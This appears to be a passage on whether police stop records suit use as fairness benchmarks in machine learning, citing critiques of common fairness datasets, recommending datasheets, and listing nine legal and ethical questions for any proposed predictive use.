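Fabris and colleagues question whether the three most popular fairness datasets are suitable as general benchmarks, citing contrived tasks, noisy data, coding mistakes and age. Several of these complaints also apply to the stop records. The reasons officers record for stops are noisy, the busiest years are over a decade old, and predicting weapons among people already stopped is contrived unless the prediction corresponds to a real decision.

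In *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), Michelle Bao, Angela Zhou and colleagues argued more broadly that a better fairness score on criminal-justice data may not lead to fairer treatment of anyone, because the labels contain police decisions and a court or department will not use the model as the experiment assumes. They urged researchers to stop using such data as generic benchmarks and to engage with the setting the data come from. Zhou has worked closely with the stop records herself, as a co-author of the study of residual unfairness.

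Fabris and colleagues recommend documenting datasets with *datasheets*, which answer standard questions about why and how the data were collected and what they are suitable for. A datasheet for the stop files should give the years and form version, explain whose outcomes are missing, and name the decision the label is supposed to inform. Researchers who only need a large table with protected attributes can use the updated census data prepared to replace the Adult dataset, because readers are unlikely to take those results as advice on whom to search.

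### Questions for a proposed use

1. Would the model do better than simply making fewer stops? Officers' past judgment is not the only alternative.
2. Which records come from periods of unlawful policing, and what happens to the predictions without them? This is Richardson and colleagues' objection.
3. Can a high score ever serve as grounds for a stop? If so, the model can lend authority to stops that would otherwise have none.
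4. How many unarmed people would police stop in a year, and how many of them repeatedly? A hit rate answers neither question.
5. Does the use fit the purpose for which the records became public? People who never consented have most reason to object when it does not.
6. What has the person done, apart from resembling others in the data? The Fourth Amendment requires an answer.
7. Would anyone's result change if only their race changed? If so, the department must be ready to defend the rule under strict scrutiny.
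8. Can outsiders inspect the inputs, the saved predictions and a log of their use? Without these, nobody can verify a department's claim that it leaves stop records out.
9. For a research paper, what real decision does the prediction represent? If there is none, another dataset would probably serve better.
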